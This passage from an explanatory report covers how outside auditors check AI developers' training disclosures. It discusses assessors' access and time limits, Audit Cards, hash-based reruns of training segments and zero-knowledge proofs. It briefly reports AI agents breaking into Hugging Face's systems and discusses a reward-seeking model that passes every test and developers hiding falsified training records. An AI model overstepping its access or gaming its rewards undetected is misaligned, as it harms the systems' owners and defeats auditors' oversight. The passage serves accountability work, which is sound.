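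Critics doubt that these arrangements are independent enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and may need approval to talk to particular staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects its assessments to deepen over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

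Time can limit an audit as much as access does. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers had six days on site and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Three people spending five minutes on each episode would need more than ten eight-hour days to read the 2,995 episodes needed to find a one-in-a-thousand fault.

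### Reporting the audit itself

Readers need to know an audit's limits to judge it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that auditors report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

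Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, and only three covered how the company selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None explained what change to the model would make the results out of date. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks in the study called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

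The newer agreements improve on this. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. For a reward audit, the card should also report who drew the sample of logs, how many episodes the auditors read, which fields of the disclosure they did not test, and what the company redacted. A finding of no exposed reasoning is much stronger evidence if the auditors drew 3,000 episodes themselves than if the company selected 50 for them.

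An Audit Card cannot prove that its contents are true. Staufer's team compares this problem to fraud in other fields, where formal scrutiny and legal action provide some protection.

### Proving that a training run took place

Auditors could rely less on a company's logs if the company could prove that it trained the model as described. One way to do this is to have the auditor repeat parts of the training. During training, the company regularly saves the model, the data, the scores and the random numbers it used, and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The auditor later picks some segments at random, reruns them from the saved model and checks that the result matches the next saved version.

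Suppose the invented assistant's 2,000 training steps are divided into 100 segments, and the developer has falsified five. An auditor who reruns 20 segments at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. A 95% chance requires rerunning 45 segments, which takes almost half the original computation. Reading grader inputs takes far less, so an auditor would probably use reruns only for the most important claims.

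Rerunning part of the training may not exactly reproduce the original run, even if the developer has been honest. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In reinforcement learning, this tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and then the rest of the answer and its reward. The auditor can avoid part of this problem by using the stored answers, checking that the saved model could plausibly have written them, and recalculating only the rewards and the model update. Some small differences will remain, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes among them. Tasks that depended on live websites or users may be impossible to repeat.

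Cryptographic proofs could let auditors check training without rerunning it or seeing the developer's secrets. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. Published demonstrations for training have involved networks much smaller than commercial language models, because producing the proof takes far more computation than the training.

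Proving a small part of the process is more realistic. A developer could prove that it combined two hidden scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because combining them takes only two multiplications and an addition per answer. The proof would not cover where the scores came from.

Neither approach guarantees that the original record was honest. A hash prevents a developer from changing a record later, but a developer can hash a false one. The auditor would still have to confirm that the final saved model is the one customers use, and that nobody trained it further after the recorded run.

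### Claims that remain out of reach

No current method can establish that a disclosure is complete. An auditor can find a hidden term in a logged reward, but might never learn of a separate training run that nobody logged. Comparing the recorded training with a data centre's total use of computing power could reveal a large missing run, but not a brief round of fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

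These tests also can't verify statements about purpose. A developer might write that it added user feedback to make answers more useful, when it wanted people to spend more time in the app. Internal messages could reveal this, but assessors without access to them may never find out. A promise not to adjust training in response to safety test results is similarly hard to check, because an engineer can change a reward after seeing a poor result without recording the reason.

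An auditor also can't verify which goal a model learned from its rewards. Retraining the model without a particular reward could show whether that reward contributed to a behaviour, but this would be very expensive for the largest models. Even then, the auditor could not tell an honest model from a reward-seeking one that behaves the same way in every test.
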